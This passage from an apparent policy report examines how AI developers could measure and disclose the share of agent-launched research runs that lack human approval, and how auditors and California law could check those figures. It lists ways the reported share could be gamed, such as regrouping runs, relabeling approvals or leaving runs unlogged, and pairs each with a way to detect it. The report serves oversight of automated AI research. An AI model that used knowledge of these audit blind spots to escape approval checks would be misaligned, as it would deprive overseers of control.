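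The next table applies each measure to the invented month, assuming that the company reserves the 20 large runs for people.

| Measure | What it would report | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single share, named-run rule | 75% | the size of the runs and the kinds of approval |
| Table by approval type, with coverage | the five lines above | whether approvers used their own judgment |
| Permission list | which runs need approval | the 80 runs that nobody approved, if they broke the rules |
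| Survey on high-stakes decisions | AI's role in the 20 large runs | the other 2,080 runs |
| Computing by activity | 188,000 GPU-hours of training, 12,000 of evaluation | who launched and approved the runs |
| Reserved decisions and breaches | 20 reserved runs, no breaches | everything outside the list |
| Override rate | how often people rejected planted flaws | runs that no approver saw |

The table by approval type is the best basis for regular reporting because it covers every run and lets readers who disagree about what counts as approval calculate their own figures. Its main weakness is that it doesn't distinguish careless approvals from careful ones, so the company should publish the override rate next to it. A list of decisions reserved for humans would show what the company has promised. The single percentage of runs launched without approval is acceptable as a headline if the table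 is directly below it.

### Ways to improve the figure without changing the work

A company under pressure to report a low share could regroup its runs, for example by packing each suite of 20 evaluations into one job. The published table would expose this, because the line for blanket approvals would still show 12,000 GPU-hours but 60 runs instead of 1,200.

Relabeling an approval is harder to spot from outside. If the company called its blanket approval for evaluations a batch, the named-run share would drop to 18%. But a batch needs a complete list of runs before the first one launches, and an auditor can ask for that list and check when it was made. The company could also send the auditor a fingerprint of the whole register every day, so that any later change to an old entry, such as an approval added after the fact, would produce a mismatch.

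Staff could also launch the agents' runs themselves. If an agent prepares 400 configurations and an employee submits them all in an afternoon, the log shows 400 human launches. Publishing the number of launches per person would make this obvious, since few people can design that many experiments so quickly.

Finally, some runs might never be logged. Chan and colleagues worry that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. One check is to compare the logged GPU-hours with the hardware's capacity. A cluster of 1,000 chips provides 720,000 GPU-hours in a 30-day month. If the log accounts for 500,000 and the chips were idle for another 100,000, the company has to explain the remaining 120,000.

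### Comparability, secrecy and tired approvers

Even honest companies may define a run or an approval differently, and Chan and colleagues warn that comparing or combining the companies' figures could then be misleading. If a company publishes its definitions with the table and recalculates its old figures whenever a definition changes, readers can follow that company over time. But reliable comparisons between companies need a common standard. Pistillo and colleagues want the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to set up a task force to write one quickly.

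Companies can reasonably object that these figures reveal strategy. Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of computing as highly sensitive and note that many developers stopped disclosing their pretraining compute in 2024. Attackers could also use permission lists to find weak controls. The table by approval type is less revealing, but if large, individually approved runs suddenly increased, competitors might still infer that a new model was coming. A company could remove most of that risk by publishing percentages a few months late and giving the government the full numbers in confidence.

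Chan and colleagues also suggest reporting some metrics as totals for the whole industry. That works poorly for approvals. If the company in the invented month and the rival from the earlier comparison published only a combined figure, their named-run share would be 54%, which hides that the company's share is 75% and the rival's is 10%. With only two companies, the total also wouldn't keep their numbers secret from each other, because each could subtract its own to find the other's.

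A more serious objection is that reporting the share would encourage companies to request more approvals, and that people would then give each one less thought. In the invented month, 1,580 runs have no approval by name. Approving them one at a time would mean about 75 requests every working day. At five minutes each, that is 132 hours, or most of a working month for one person. It would probably be much better to spend those hours on the 30 approvals that people already give to named runs, which would allow more than four hours for each.

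The objection is a good reason not to set a target for the share, but it doesn't justify keeping the share secret. A company that reports its blanket approvals and budgets doesn't need to replace them with hundreds of one-click approvals. It could also report how many approvals its busiest approver gives in a day, so that readers can judge whether that person has time to think about each one.

It would be hard to choose a sensible target for the share of experiments launched without approval. Bodkin and colleagues ask what value of Chan and colleagues' metrics would indicate excessive risk, and the same question applies here. Nobody knows whether 40% is dangerous. The limit for breaches of a list of reserved decisions is clearly zero, because any breach means that the company's controls failed.

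### What an auditor could sample

An outside auditor could start with runs from the scheduler's own records and look for each one in the launch log, which would reveal any the log is missing. The auditor could then take runs that the log marks as approved, find the approvals in the register and check that the configurations match. For some of these runs, the auditor would also interview the approver. The auditor could also submit a harmless run under an expired approval and see whether the scheduler writes "none".

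If 1% of the log's lines are wrong, an auditor who checks 300 randomly chosen runs has a 95% chance of finding at least one error, by the same formula as for comprehension audits. But in the invented month, a random sample of 300 would include about 171 evaluations and only three of the 20 large runs. It makes more sense to check every large run and all 32 approvals, and sample the rest. The auditor could also pick GPU-hours at random instead of runs, so that half of the picks would come from large runs.

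The most informative sample might start from a finished model. The auditor picks a few choices in its training recipe, such as the decision to remove duplicates, and traces each back to the experiments behind it. If most of those experiments ran without human approval, agents may have shaped the model more than the company-wide share of unapproved experiments suggests. Compared with a random sample of runs, this also more directly tests the promise that no AI system will improve itself without human approval.

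Existing audits wouldn't necessarily cover how a developer records and reports the count. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI are both certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, which checks whether management processes exist. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, doesn't require access to the development process, the code or the staff, so an evaluator could meet it without seeing a launch log. A framework by Brundage and others comes closer, because from the second of its four levels upward, auditors have deep access for at least several months and can interview staff about how processes work in practice.

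### What the law asks about internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in 2026, requires large developers to explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law also provides a confidential channel for sending summaries of those assessments to the state, and exempts the reports from public records requests. Developers who don't comply can face a civil penalty. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

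None of these duties requires a company to count launches or approvals. A developer could comply by describing its approval policy in general terms, without keeping a launch log. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that the act requires neither independent audits nor traceability, and doesn't address operator fatigue or people's tendency to trust automated systems too much. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) calls in its findings for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", which the rules don't yet provide for experiments.

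*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law lets companies design and disclose their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. The law was meant to leave some questions for later rules, which the resulting evidence can inform. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

The companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models have committed to sharing safety and security reports on their models with the European Commission's AI Office. Pistillo and colleagues suggest using those reports, and the ones that California and New York require, to disclose how much work companies have handed over to agents. They find that existing rules largely don't require this disclosure.

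California may soon ask companies to report more about their use of AI in research. In November, after State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) was signed in September, the state's Government Operations Agency recommended several changes to the law. According to Pistillo and colleagues, one would make companies report automation levels much as Anthropic did when it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work. Automation levels don't show whether a person approved the runs. If the legislature takes up the recommendation, adding the table by approval type would provide that information with little extra work for companies that keep a launch log.

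*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists other recommendations, including independent testing throughout training and development, and state power to cap recursive self-improvement. California has already passed two laws that could supply the auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

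Focal News reports in *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) that a newer bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit the share of computing that the five fastest-moving developers may spend on recursive self-improvement. Developers would also have to file monthly safety reports, which an independent party would verify. To enforce the cap, the state would have to decide which runs count as self-improvement. It is unclear, for example, whether an agent's test of duplicate removal would count. The scheduler can't check a run's purpose, so compliance would depend partly on how companies label their studies.
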